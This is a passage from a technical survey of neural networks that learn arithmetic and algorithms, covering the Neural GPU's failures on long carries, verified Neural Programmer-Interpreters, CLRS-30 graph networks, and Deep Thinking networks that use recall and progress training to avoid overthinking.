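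Price and colleagues tested these choices more systematically, on 13 tasks with about 15 seeds per task. They counted a run as successful if it got over 99% of answers completely right. For networks with 128 numbers per cell, the success rates were:

| Version | Training lengths | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Neural GPU | 99% | 53% |
| Without cutoff | 99% | 45% |
| Without dropout | 100% | 46% |
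| Without relaxed weight sharing | 77% | 62% |
| Residual block instead of gates | 91% | 18% |

Kaiser and Sutskever called relaxed weight sharing crucial for multiplication. It made the training examples easier to fit, but across tasks, the runs without it generalised more often.

### From binary to decimal multiplication

Kaiser and Sutskever had failed to train a Neural GPU on long decimal multiplication. Price and colleagues succeeded by using larger networks and teaching them multiplication in smaller number bases first:

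| Order of bases | 128 numbers per cell | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
| 2, then 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | Works | Works | Works |

The largest network learned its training examples perfectly when trained only on decimal numbers, but it did not generalise to longer ones. Using base 4 as an intermediate step in training worked better than using base 5, perhaps because each base-4 digit is a pair of binary digits.

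A network can also learn too narrow a rule from a curriculum. When networks that had learned to multiply two binary numbers were then trained to multiply three, they fitted the new examples but got every longer test wrong. Results improved when the number of factors varied at random during training. A network trained on 41-symbol binary expressions that mixed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division got 30% of 201-symbol expressions completely right.

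### Carries that random tests miss

Price and colleagues then gave sums with long carries to addition networks that solved more than 99% of long random sums. The networks typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 places.

In the binary sum 01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000, the lowest place produces a carry and the next six pass it on. If the last digit of the second number were 0, there would be no carry and every digit of the answer would be different.

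Such chains are rare because the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one only where the two digits differ. Two 1s always produce a carry, and two 0s never do. Random digits differ half the time, so the chance of a *k*-place carry is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 places.

Longer numbers have more places where a carry can start, but long carries remain rare in random sums. Each place starts a carry with probability ¼. A carry that passes through at least 20 places occurs in about one in 50,000 random 100-bit sums and one in 2,000 random 2,000-bit sums. The perfect addition scores of 2015 are therefore weak evidence of how the Neural GPU handles carries this long.

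In decimal addition, a place passes a carry on only if its two digits add up to 9, which has a one in ten chance. Most decimal networks became unreliable after carries of 6 digits, which are about as rare in random sums as 20-digit carries are in binary.

Training on sums with long carries helped only up to the carry lengths in the training data. The training numbers had at most 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that, and networks trained this way usually handled carries of 20 digits but not of 30.

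### One network in eighteen

To see how much depends on chance, Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 different seeds. For each one, they found the carry length at which more than half of its answers were wrong. This length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the networks, and almost none fell between 9 and 33. It was at least 33 digits for 5.5% and at least 52 for 1%. The best network reached 112.

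Among the better networks, the share that could handle carries of a given length fell roughly as a power of that length. By extrapolation, the researchers estimated that finding one that could handle 1,000-digit carries would take about 200 million training runs.

### Two times two with 99 zeros in front

Multiplication networks had the same trouble with carries, and also failed on some easy problems. One network got fewer than 1% of random 100-digit decimal products wrong and correctly multiplied 2 by 2. But when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, the answer contained a string of wrong digits. With the same padding, the network got 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers wrong. Random tests would almost never reveal these failures, because the chance that a random 100-digit number starts with 99 zeros is 10⁻⁹⁹.

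Networks trained from different seeds failed on different padded products, so averaging several networks removes these errors, but not the errors on long carries, which all the networks made.

### A proxy or a noisy algorithm

Most of these networks may have learned a proxy, such as a rule that checks only the nearest places for the start of a carry. Or they may have learned the right algorithm but executed it imprecisely, so that a carry faded a little at every place until it disappeared. The gates with values just below 1 could cause this fading.

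The seed study suggests that most networks learned the proxy. Their limits fell into two separate groups, whereas networks all running the same noisy algorithm would be expected to have limits spread over a continuous range. The larger group also failed on carries much shorter than the 20-digit numbers used in training. Carries of 6 decimal digits and 20 binary places are similarly rare, which also suggests that the limit depended on which cases came up in training, though decimal digits may simply be harder to represent precisely.

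The training data were long enough to contain the rule. He and Wu calculate that inputs of size 9 or less cover every situation that a procedure for binary addition on their own design will ever face.

The noisy reading fits the smaller group better, because those networks passed carries much farther than any in training and then failed at widely varying distances. The errors with padded zeros also look more like imprecision, since they differed from seed to seed. The failure at 30 digits after training on 20 fits both readings, because training strengthens a fading signal only until it survives the longest carry in the examples. Deciding between the readings would require tracing a carry through a network's internal states, which Price and colleagues did not do.

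### Repairs tested on random numbers

Freivalds and Liepins tried to make training reliable (*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, 2017). They replaced the smooth functions in the gates with piecewise-linear versions that reach their limits exactly, and added a small penalty for units pushed too far towards those limits. They also introduced diagonal gates. The original gates can preserve a value only by leaving it in place. Diagonal gates keep a third of the values in place, shift a third up one row and shift the rest down one row, so the network can move data without changing it.

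Their network reached 99% per-symbol accuracy on products of 200-bit numbers after about 800 training steps on examples of at most 20 bits. All five training runs did well at that length, whereas the original design reached 90% only in some runs. Without the straight-line functions, the networks fitted the training examples but generalised poorly.

Exact-match accuracy was less impressive. With 2,000-bit numbers, the best of the five networks got 19 of 1,024 products wrong. Most of the networks also made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes even on training examples. A network that had learned a method that works only up to a certain length would usually get short inputs right, so some of these errors are probably due to imprecision. All the tests used random numbers, so they don't show whether the new gates help with long carries.

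The same research group later tried to reduce computation. Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Šostaks (2019), in *Neural Shuffle-Exchange Networks*, arranged the layers like the switches in a communications network, so that data can cross an input of length *n* in about log *n* layers. Trained on up to 64 symbols, the network added numbers in 512-symbol inputs with 98% per-symbol accuracy, better than the improved Neural GPU. It could also learn multiplication, but did not generalize to longer inputs on that task, possibly because its total computation grows only as *n* log *n*. A simpler version by Draguns, Ozoliņš and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Shuffle-Exchange Network for Fast Processing of Long Sequences*, also beat the improved Neural GPU on every task except multiplication. Neither paper reports a test on long carries.

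### Long carries in 2026

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested the worst case directly. Like the Neural GPU, Wei's network applies one local convolution repeatedly, but it rounds each cell to one of a few discrete states after every step, so small errors disappear before they can build up. Wei describes the Neural GPU's cutoff as an early and crude attempt at the same thing.

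The network, which has 99 weights and was trained on 16-bit inputs, correctly added 1 to a number made entirely of 1s at every length tested, up to a million bits. It runs until its state stops changing, which took 22 steps for a random million-bit sum and 1,000,001 steps for the million-bit sum with the longest carry. But the task was easier to learn than the 2015 task, because the digits arrived in matching pairs and the network was trained on the correct next state for each step instead of only the final answer.

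In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) gave a similar network a grid that already contained the product of every pair of digits. To multiply, the network had to shift these products into place and resolve the carries. With 321 weights and training on 2 to 6 bits, it was right on every product tested, up to 4,096 bits. All ten seeds succeeded at this size, but only three did with 81 weights. Five of the seven failures involved misaligned carries. The tests at each length above 16 bits used only 50 random pairs, so they again leave rare long carries unexamined.

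Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, kept closer to the original problem by training cellular automata from final answers alone. They tested two 8-bit adders on all 65,536 possible pairs, including those with the longest carries, and found 7 errors in one and 6 in the other. The carry moved through the grid as a wave at about 3.5 steps per bit, which is the kind of internal evidence missing for the Neural GPU. But these exhaustive tests used the same number of bits as training. Adders trained on 3 bits reached at least 98% per-symbol accuracy on 8 bits, though 8 bits is far shorter than the carries on which the Neural GPU failed. Three of the four networks tested also lost many of their correct answers when run for 256 steps, twice the training maximum.

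Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) made the most extensive comparison with the Neural GPU, using new networks that learn by imitating each action of a program on a grid of symbols. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, they required success on random numbers and on every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, the hardest cases they had found. By this standard, they reported that the Neural GPU handled no more than 20 digits for binary addition and 8 for binary multiplication, compared with 2,000 on random numbers. In the expanded study, *Differentiable Exact Learning*, the new networks passed at 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, in both binary and decimal, after training on at most 3 and 5 digits respectively.

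However, sums of repeated digits never contain the kind of carry that defeated the Neural GPU. In 999 + 999, every place produces its own carry. In 444 + 555, every place would pass a carry on, but none starts. The evidence on long carries comes from proofs instead. The researchers extracted a small finite-state machine from each trained network and proved that these machines add and multiply correctly for numbers of any length, including numbers with leading zeros. The proofs apply to the original networks only if the networks' internal states follow the extracted machines on all inputs, which the researchers could check only on samples.

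## Networks trained on the individual steps of an algorithm

The Neural GPU trained only on problems and their answers, which did not show how to pass a carry from one digit to the next. Researchers can instead run the intended algorithm, record every step, and train a network to reproduce each one. With some designs, they can prove the learned procedure correct for inputs of any size by checking it case by case. But a network can reproduce every step in its training data and still fail on larger inputs.

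### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) describes a network, the NPI, that works by calling subprograms. For addition, it has a scratch pad whose four rows hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the network reads only the four cells at the pointers. The main program, ADD, calls ADD1 to add the current column, then LSHIFT to move the pointers one column left, and repeats until no digits remain.

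A single LSTM runs all the programs. Each program has its own learned vector *p*, and at each step the LSTM computes

h(t) = LSTM(s(t), p(t), h(t−1))

where *s* encodes the visible cells and the program's arguments. From *h* the network works out whether the current program has finished, which program to call next, and with what arguments. A called program starts with a hidden state of zero. The caller's hidden state waits on a stack until the called program ends.

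The training data are execution traces, which record every call and the values at the pointers when it was made. Training raises the probability of the correct next program, arguments and stopping decision at every step. Because each trace contains many correct decisions, the NPI needs few traces. With eight traces it learned to sort 20-digit arrays almost perfectly, while an LSTM that produced the sorted array directly needed more than 250 examples.

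After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the NPI made no errors on numbers of up to 3,000 digits, the longest tested. The format of the problem accounts for part of this result. An ordinary LSTM also reached just over 2,000 digits when it received the digits in matching pairs and wrote each answer digit immediately.

The NPI did less well at bubble sort, which sweeps through an array repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Trained on arrays of up to 20 digits, it could sort arrays of up to about 60. Beyond that, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps, which Reed and de Freitas attributed to counting. The network didn't need to count, because the scratch pad signals when a pointer reaches the end of the array, but it apparently relied partly on its hidden state, which carries over from step to step throughout a sweep.

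### Programs that call themselves

Cai and colleagues kept the NPI but changed its traces. In their version, ADD adds one column, moves the pointers and then calls itself instead of looping. Because each call resets the hidden state, the network has no record of how many columns it has added. Bubble sort needed the same change in the main program, in the sweep, and in the return to the start of the array. When they changed only the main program, accuracy was 23% on arrays of three digits and 0% on arrays of eight.

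The researchers trained recursive and non-recursive networks on the same problems. Except for addition, they tested each size on 30 random problems:

| Task | Training problems | Non-recursive network | Recursive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | 100% up to 5,000 digits | 100% up to 5,000 digits |
| Bubble sort | 100, up to 2 elements | 100% at 2, 7% at 3, 0% at 8 | 100% up to 90 |
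| Bubble sort, shown comparisons instead of digits | 3, with 6 or 7 elements | 87% at 7, 7% at 8, 0% at 9 | 100% up to 70 |
| Topological sort | 1 graph with 5 nodes | 7% at 5, 0% at 8 | 100% up to 70 |
| Quicksort | 4 arrays of 5 elements | 100% at 7, 73% at 11, 3% at 25 | 100% up to 70 |

The second bubble-sort network broke down just beyond its longest training array, which suggests that it had learned a rule tied to that length. But recursion isn't always necessary for good results. The non-recursive network was as accurate as the recursive one at addition, and also at topological sort when it trained on six graphs instead of one. However, there is no proof that the non-recursive network will work on every input in those cases.

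### Checking every case of addition

The proof works because one call to ADD involves only two neighbouring columns. The call adds the right-hand column, moves left, reads the next column and calls itself. The next call starts from the same blank state, so nothing else about the problem can affect it. The number of possible situations is therefore finite, however long the numbers are. He and Wu's later count of situations for binary addition uses a similar idea.

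Cai and colleagues define V as the set of all sequences of observations that can occur within one call. They check that, for every sequence in V, the network takes the same next step as the correct program. Since the network always responds to the same sequence in the same way, testing each one once is enough. They built 20,181 addition problems that together cover V, and the network's traces matched the correct ones on all of them.

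Counting the cases directly gives the same total, 20,181. The right-hand column has 100 possible pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, which makes 200 cases. Each can occur with any of 100 pairs in the column to its left, which makes 20,000. The last column adds 100 pairs of single-digit numbers without an incoming carry and 81 pairs of non-zero digits with an incoming carry.

This also handles the long carries that the Neural GPU got wrong. The network writes each carry to the scratch pad as a digit, and the next call reads it from there, so the carry can't fade. A carry through a thousand columns only repeats cases that the researchers have already checked.

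The proof covers only numbers of equal length without leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues say that extra test problems would remove both restrictions. It also assumes that the scratch pad and pointers work properly and that V is complete. The researchers established V's completeness by reasoning through the correct program.

For other tasks, they simplified the problem to keep V manageable. In bubble sort, the network they verified receives as input which of two elements is larger instead of their digits, so one array of ten elements covers every case. They also rewrote quicksort because an earlier version, which generalised just as well in practice, was too complicated to check.

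### Thirty textbook algorithms

The NPI needs a scratch pad and a set of subprograms designed for each task. Neural algorithmic reasoning, a later line of research, trains one general kind of network on the steps of many algorithms. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's standard benchmark, CLRS-30, which contains 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including methods for sorting, finding shortest paths and matching strings. Every problem is represented as a graph. In sorting, for example, each list element is a node. The networks are mostly graph neural networks, in which each node updates its numbers using messages from other nodes, and all nodes share the same weights.

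The benchmark provides the algorithm's intermediate states, which it calls hints. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) gives the left and right pointers of quicksort as an example. Insertion sort takes the elements one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, so the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 changes as follows:

2, 5, 4, 3, 1 → 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 → 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 → 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The hints record the order after each step, the current element and the slot it goes into. The training loss adds the errors on these hints to the error on the answer:

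loss = output loss + Σₜ hint loss(t)

During training, the network receives the correct hints at about half the steps and its own predictions at the others. At test time it has only its own predictions, but the original setup still gives it the number of steps to run.

Networks train on problems with 16 nodes and are tested on problems with 64. The scores are based on individual predictions, such as which element comes before another, not whole problems. One of the first networks scored over 90% on nearly all tasks at 16 nodes but averaged 45% at 64. The best of the original baselines averaged 51%.

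Scores are now much higher. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) averaged 96.6%. Its network keeps a state for every pair of nodes and updates it through each possible third node, much as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm checks whether going through C shortens the route from A to B. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) used the same structure without hints and reached 97.0% with a separate network for each task and 97.2% with one network for all thirty. Choosing between two designs for each task raised the average to 98.0%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. When the choices were registered at the start, the average was 94.8%.

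A high score at 64 nodes doesn't guarantee much about larger problems, partly because the paths in the standard test are short. In its Bellman–Ford task, which is to find shortest paths, the longest correct path in each graph has only four to seven links. On graphs of 256 nodes with much longer paths, one of Mohsenvand's networks fell to 77%, while another still scored 98%. Half of the second network passes on only yes-or-no results, such as whether one count is larger than another, so small errors have less chance to build up. On depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before backing up, a network that passes on only yes-or-no results throughout was right on every test graph of up to 128 nodes.

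### Forcing states into a finite set

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) applied this restriction more strictly, in a network that learns from hints. After every step, each node and link must be in one of a fixed set of states, such as "reached" or "not reached". Each node takes a message from exactly one neighbour. The network keeps numbers such as link lengths separate from these states. It uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states have equal priority, and can change them only by fixed operations such as addition.

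The researchers trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600, a hundred times as many. The table shows scores at 1,600 nodes, averaged over five seeds, for their network and a Pointer Graph Network, the better of two baselines.

| Task | Baseline: nodes right | Baseline: whole graphs right | Discrete network: whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0% | 100% |
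| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 66.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Eccentricity (distance to the farthest node) | – | 83.0% | 100% |

Without the fixed states, their network did no better than the baselines.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also showed that their trained networks are correct on graphs of any size. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and both come from finite sets, so the researchers could check the result of every combination against the original algorithm. They also checked how each node chooses a neighbour, confirming for every pair of states that having the best number, such as the shortest distance, makes a neighbour more likely to be chosen. Together these checks show that the networks match the algorithm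 at every step on every input. The plots for earlier networks showed this only for a few examples.

The proof covers only networks that have passed the checks, and a new training run isn't guaranteed to produce one. The number of steps still comes from the original algorithm. The restrictions also rule out some simple operations, such as averaging over all neighbours in a single step, so the design can't follow some CLRS-30 algorithms step for step.

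### Whether the traces supply the algorithm

A network trained this way is arguably given the algorithm instead of discovering it, since researchers choose the NPI's subprograms and decide where its programs call themselves. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) shows how much help a network may need. The network was trained on lists of 16 numbers and correctly sorted all its test lists of 128. But it received the result of every comparison, a fixed set of roles for the list elements, and the correct state at every step. It also had a separate training signal for whether the current element had reached its place. Without that signal, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16.

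One reply is that answers alone may not identify an algorithm. All correct sorting methods give the same output, so only the intermediate steps can distinguish insertion sort from bubble sort. Traces don't contain the whole rule either. The 200 addition problems that Cai and colleagues used for training contain at most 600 of the 20,181 cases they checked, so the network had to infer at least 97% of the cases from the others. The long-term aim is also to combine such networks with noisy real-world data, which a conventional algorithm can't take directly as input.

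However, this doesn't show that hints improve results. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that the standard CLRS-30 network for insertion sort made little use of the hints. Its error on the hints barely fell during training, while its error on the answer fell quickly. When they read out the network's answer after only four steps, it was already correct for 32 of 64 lists, although insertion sort needs at least 14 steps on any of them. Their training run was short, so longer training might have made the network follow the hints more closely.

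Yu and colleagues found that removing hints improved most tasks and gave better results on problems of up to 256 nodes. But hints still help on some tasks. Ten of the thirty scores behind their 96.6% average come from training with hints, and their runs without hints averaged 94.8%. Hints also seemed essential for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network. Trained without hints on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, it never reached a perfect score. The best versions used their *k* states to number the first *k* layers of nodes and failed on nodes farther away, so they had learned a proxy based on distance.

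A network can also reproduce every training hint and still learn a proxy. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained 23 networks on breadth-first search, with the set of nodes reached so far as the hint. On large graphs made of long chains of tightly connected groups, six networks marked nodes as reached before the search would have reached them. All six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, but 99% of those graphs were at most five links deep, so the hints rarely covered what should happen after the fifth step.

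The researchers traced the fault to the number of neighbours each node has, which the network received as an input but did not need. On densely connected graphs, this input gradually pushed the hidden state towards values that made the network output "reached". Holding the input at a typical value removed all the failures, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. Resetting the hidden state every four steps repaired five of the six networks, which fits Cai and colleagues' reason for resetting it at every call.

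A network trained without step supervision can also be proved correct if its design keeps its states simple enough to check. Mohsenvand trained networks with only yes-or-no answers to decide whether one person is another's ancestor, given up to 16 statements about who is whose parent. A language model read the sentences, and the network combined the facts. Each trained network amounts to a finite table, and two finite checks proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task are correct for any number of statements. The proofs assume that the language model reads each sentence correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks on answers alone, for mazes and prefix sums.

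## Deep Thinking networks: repeating one residual block for longer

Training on answers alone gives a network no information about how many steps a method should take. Schwarzschild and colleagues made that number adjustable with Deep Thinking networks, which apply one block of layers a fixed number of times in training and more times on larger problems. The first versions, from 2021, solved problems only slightly larger than those in training, and they lost correct answers when they ran too long. In 2022, after two changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved most 201 × 201 mazes. Results have since varied widely between training runs, and the approach has worked less well in games.

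### One block, many iterations

The networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues have three parts. An encoder *p*, a single convolutional layer, turns the problem into a grid of features, with many numbers at each position. The recurrent block *r*, a residual block of four convolutional layers, updates this grid. An output head *h*, three more layers, turns it into an answer. With *m* iterations, the network computes

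f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

where rᵐ means applying *r* to its own output *m* times. Ten iterations make 44 layers, and thirty make 124. Since every layer is a convolution, the same weights work on inputs of any size, and the answer has one entry for each bit, pixel or square of the input.

The Neural GPU also repeats convolutions, but its number of steps always equals the input length. In a Deep Thinking network, the user chooses the number of steps, *m*, so the network can also run longer on a harder problem of the same size.

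### Three tasks with easy and hard versions

The tasks are running parity (prefix sums), mazes and chess puzzles. *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023) describes how the data are made. For a maze, a program starts with every wall in place and removes walls until exactly one path connects any two points. It then draws each cell as 2 × 2 pixels and adds a border three pixels wide, so a 9 × 9 maze becomes an image of 24 × 24 pixels. The chess puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Each position becomes twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each type and colour of piece, which omit castling and en passant rights.

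Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 10,000 32-bit strings, 50,000 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. They report exact-match accuracy, which for chess means getting both squares of the move right. For comparison, they also trained feed-forward residual networks of the same depth, in which each block has its own weights.

At equal depth, sharing weights helped only a little. With 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 31% of 40-bit strings, compared with 25% for the feed-forward networks. On 13 × 13 mazes, the scores were 30% and 23%. Extra iterations helped much more. They raised accuracy on the longer strings above 90%. Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. The gain on chess was small.

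Greater depth alone does not explain these gains. Feed-forward networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers fitted the training strings well but solved at most 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit ones. The distance that information can travel does not explain the gains either. Each layer combines neighbouring positions, so 44 layers can already carry a bit across a 40-bit string.

The recurrent networks also needed fewer iterations on smaller problems. Some networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations solved every 16-bit test string after four iterations. Plots of the output show earlier bits settling before later ones, as they would if the network worked through the string in order.

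To get these scores, the researchers ran each network for a range of iterations and used the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence. For mazes, they averaged the confidence over all pixels. This rule avoids choosing *m* for each problem, but it means the scores don't show what happens when a network runs for too long.

### Overthinking

In one of the mazes plotted in 2021, the output was correct at iterations 7 and 8, then had a few wrong pixels at iteration 9. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found that this was a general problem and named it overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. On 48-bit strings, the original design reached 95% accuracy at about iteration 42, then collapsed. It even overthought 24-bit strings, which are shorter than those in training. Its features changed more at each iteration, eventually by enormous amounts, but the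 changes would have to shrink for the answer to settle.

Overthinking prevents the networks from solving large problems, which need many iterations. For the last bit of a 512-bit answer to depend on the first bit of the input, information has to cross 511 positions, which takes more than 100 iterations. The original networks solved no 512-bit strings.

Two aspects of the design make overthinking likely. After the encoder has run, the features are the network's only record of the problem, so the network cannot recover any information they lose. Training also computes the loss only on the output after exactly *m* iterations, so it does not constrain later ones. Bansal and colleagues introduced a remedy for each problem.

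### Recall

The first remedy, recall, gives the block the original input at every iteration:

φ(k) = r([φ(k−1), x])

Here φ(k) is the grid of features after *k* iterations, and the square brackets mean that the network stacks the input *x* on top of the features. An extra convolutional layer reduces the stack to the original size of the features, so each iteration now has five layers.

Recall also makes it easier for the network to keep its answer as the block repeats. Without recall, the same function needs a different fixed point, a set of features it leaves unchanged, for every possible problem. Recall makes the function depend on the problem, so it can have a single fixed point for each one.

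### Incremental progress training

The second remedy changes the training so that the network can't rely on the iteration number. For each batch of examples, Bansal and colleagues do the following:

1. Choose *n* at random from 0 to m − 1, and *k* at random from 1 to m − n.
2. Run *n* iterations without tracking derivatives.
3. Starting from the resulting features, run *k* more iterations with derivatives, and compute the error of the answer, L_progress.
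4. Separately, run all *m* iterations from the beginning and compute the error, L_full.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α)·L_full + α·L_progress.

Suppose *m* is 30, *n* is 12 and *k* is 7. The network must give the right answer after 19 iterations, and only the last seven affect the weight update. Those seven start from the features produced by iteration 12, including any errors in them. The next batch might require an answer after 4 iterations or 28. A routine that improves the answer from any starting point and then keeps it would therefore do much better than one that produces the answer only at iteration 30.

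The best α was 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess and 1 for prefix sums. Setting α to 1 removes the full run.

### From 9 × 9 to 201 × 201

Bansal and colleagues tested each remedy separately and both together, with 30 iterations in training. The table shows the best average accuracy at any number of test iterations:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
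| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Original Deep Thinking | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| With progress training | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| With recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| With both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall was essential for the larger inputs. Progress training mattered most for mazes. On prefix sums, it barely changed the accuracy but roughly halved the iterations needed to reach it, from 466 to 237. The random starting point also seems to help. With *n* always set to 0, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90% and varied more between runs.

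They also tried giving more weight to errors at later iterations, which penalises slow solutions. The resulting networks solved 94% of mazes at more than three times the training width (33 × 33) but none at six times (59 × 59).

On 201 × 201 mazes, the best networks solved 74 out of 100, using 2,000 iterations, or 10,004 layers. Of the 26 failures, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Each maze cell covers four pixels, so one wrong pixel does not make a different route. Counting those 20 mazes as solved would raise the score to 94%. Bansal and colleagues also show an 801 × 801 maze that a network solved in 20,000 iterations, but one example is little evidence of reliability at that size.

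Chess accuracy rose by only about 4 percentage points, and accuracy was lower still on the hardest puzzles. Extra iterations also helped little. The original network's accuracy peaked at iteration 32, just past the training range. The version with both remedies peaked at iteration 57, only slightly above what the others reached much earlier. Its main advantage was that it kept its accuracy, while the other recurrent networks declined sharply after about 70 iterations.

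All of these averages include only networks that scored at least 99% on their own training data. This threshold excluded one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks.

### Erasing and swapping the features

If a network with recall works out its answer from the input, it should recover when something disturbs its features. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13 × 13 mazes in three ways. They added random noise after the first iteration, replaced the features with zeros, or replaced them with features from 50 iterations on a different maze. The table shows the best accuracy, with the average number of iterations to a solution in brackets:

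| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% (28) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With progress training | 95% (17) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With recall | 100% (24) | 100% (36) | 96% (35) | 97% (34) |
| With both | 100% (22) | 100% (25) | 100% (22) | 100% (29) |

Networks without recall were bound to fail two of the tests, since they have no information about the maze they should solve once their features are replaced with zeros or with those of another maze. The noise test is more informative because the features still contained some trace of the problem, but the networks could not use it.

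The researchers also changed the problem during a run. After 50 iterations on a 48-bit string, they flipped one input bit. The networks with recall corrected their answers, and took longer when the bit was nearer the start, where it affects more of the output. In mazes, they moved the end point two steps closer to the start, and the networks needed only a few iterations to adjust.

In networks with recall, the features changed less and less as the network ran, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the networks converge to a fixed point. Later researchers examined more closely whether the features settle and which maze-solving procedure the networks use.

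The recoveries are good evidence that the answer depends on the current input and not on how the run began, a property later work calls path independence. They don't show that the network learned a correct algorithm, because a proxy that recomputes its answer from the input at every iteration would recover just as well. The interventions also replaced or disturbed the features as a whole, whereas a test of a particular algorithm would alter one quantity that the algorithm is supposed to store.

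### Large differences between training runs

Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, retrained the networks with both remedies from ten seeds. All ten were essentially perfect on 512-bit strings. On 59 × 59 mazes they averaged 91% with a standard deviation of 27 points, about what nine networks near 100% and one near 10% would give. The researchers then redrew the same kind of maze on smaller images, 11 pixels wide in training and 61 in testing instead of 24 and 124. The average dropped to 43%, so the networks' success depended partly on how the mazes were drawn.

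*Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) likewise describes networks with and without recall as unstable in training, especially on larger problems. To address this, it limits how strongly the block can amplify differences.

Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found a similar split on smaller mazes. They trained recall networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 31 × 31 mazes. One run almost solved the task, another reached only 48%, and the average was 74%. Progress training raised the average only to 75%, although Bansal and colleagues had reported 97% on mazes nearly twice as wide.

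Tran and colleagues suspected that training towards a single exact answer gives too little guidance when there are many plausible wrong answers. They added a second network, a critic, that scores a proposed answer to a given problem. The critic learns to score slightly blurred versions of the correct answer above the main network's answers. The main network then learns both to match the correct answer and to get a high score from the critic. This raised accuracy on 31 × 31 mazes to 99.9%. Label smoothing, a standard method that makes the target answers slightly less certain, reached 98.2% without a critic, so most of the gain doesn't require one.

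On chess, where every network had recall, progress training was the more important change:

| Training of the recall network | Best accuracy | Accuracy at iteration 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| With progress training | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| With critic | 84.8% | 11.1% |
| With both | 83.6% | 83.5% |

Recall alone therefore doesn't prevent overthinking. The network with standard training produced the right move at some point on 85% of a sample of 512 puzzles, but its final output was wrong on all 512.

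### Answers of a different size

A Deep Thinking network produces one output for each input position, which doesn't suit a task such as looking at a picture of any size and choosing one of four moves. Esteves and colleagues solved this by taking the maximum of each feature over the whole image, which gives the same number of values whatever the image's size. Taking the average worked less well. A signal at one pixel produces the same maximum in a large image as in a small one, but it contributes less to the average as the image grows.

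They also replaced the residual block with a single convolutional layer with LSTM gates, kept recall, and started training on the smallest images. They used no progress training, but their networks did not overthink. On the standard 59 × 59 mazes, the networks from all ten seeds scored 100%, with 53,000 weights instead of 784,000. On the redrawn mazes, the average was 99.97%.

The four tasks with a single answer were to choose the next step in a maze, the next step towards a visible goal, the direction to move a paddle in simplified Pong, and the next action in DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. The networks trained on images up to 20 pixels wide (15 for mazes) and were tested on images about 128 pixels wide. NeuralSolver scored 100% on all four tasks, and a recall network with the same pooling step scored between 64% and 97%. Each score is the best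 at any iteration, so fixing the number of iterations in advance might give a lower score.

Choosing single actions correctly is easier than finishing a game, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar position. The networks were therefore tested on complete games of DoorKey. On 128-pixel images, NeuralSolver earned an average reward of 98.0, close to the 99.9 of an agent built for that size, while the recall network earned 24.7. However, DoorKey has no opponent and can be solved with a simple fixed plan.

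### Perfect scores from a smaller network

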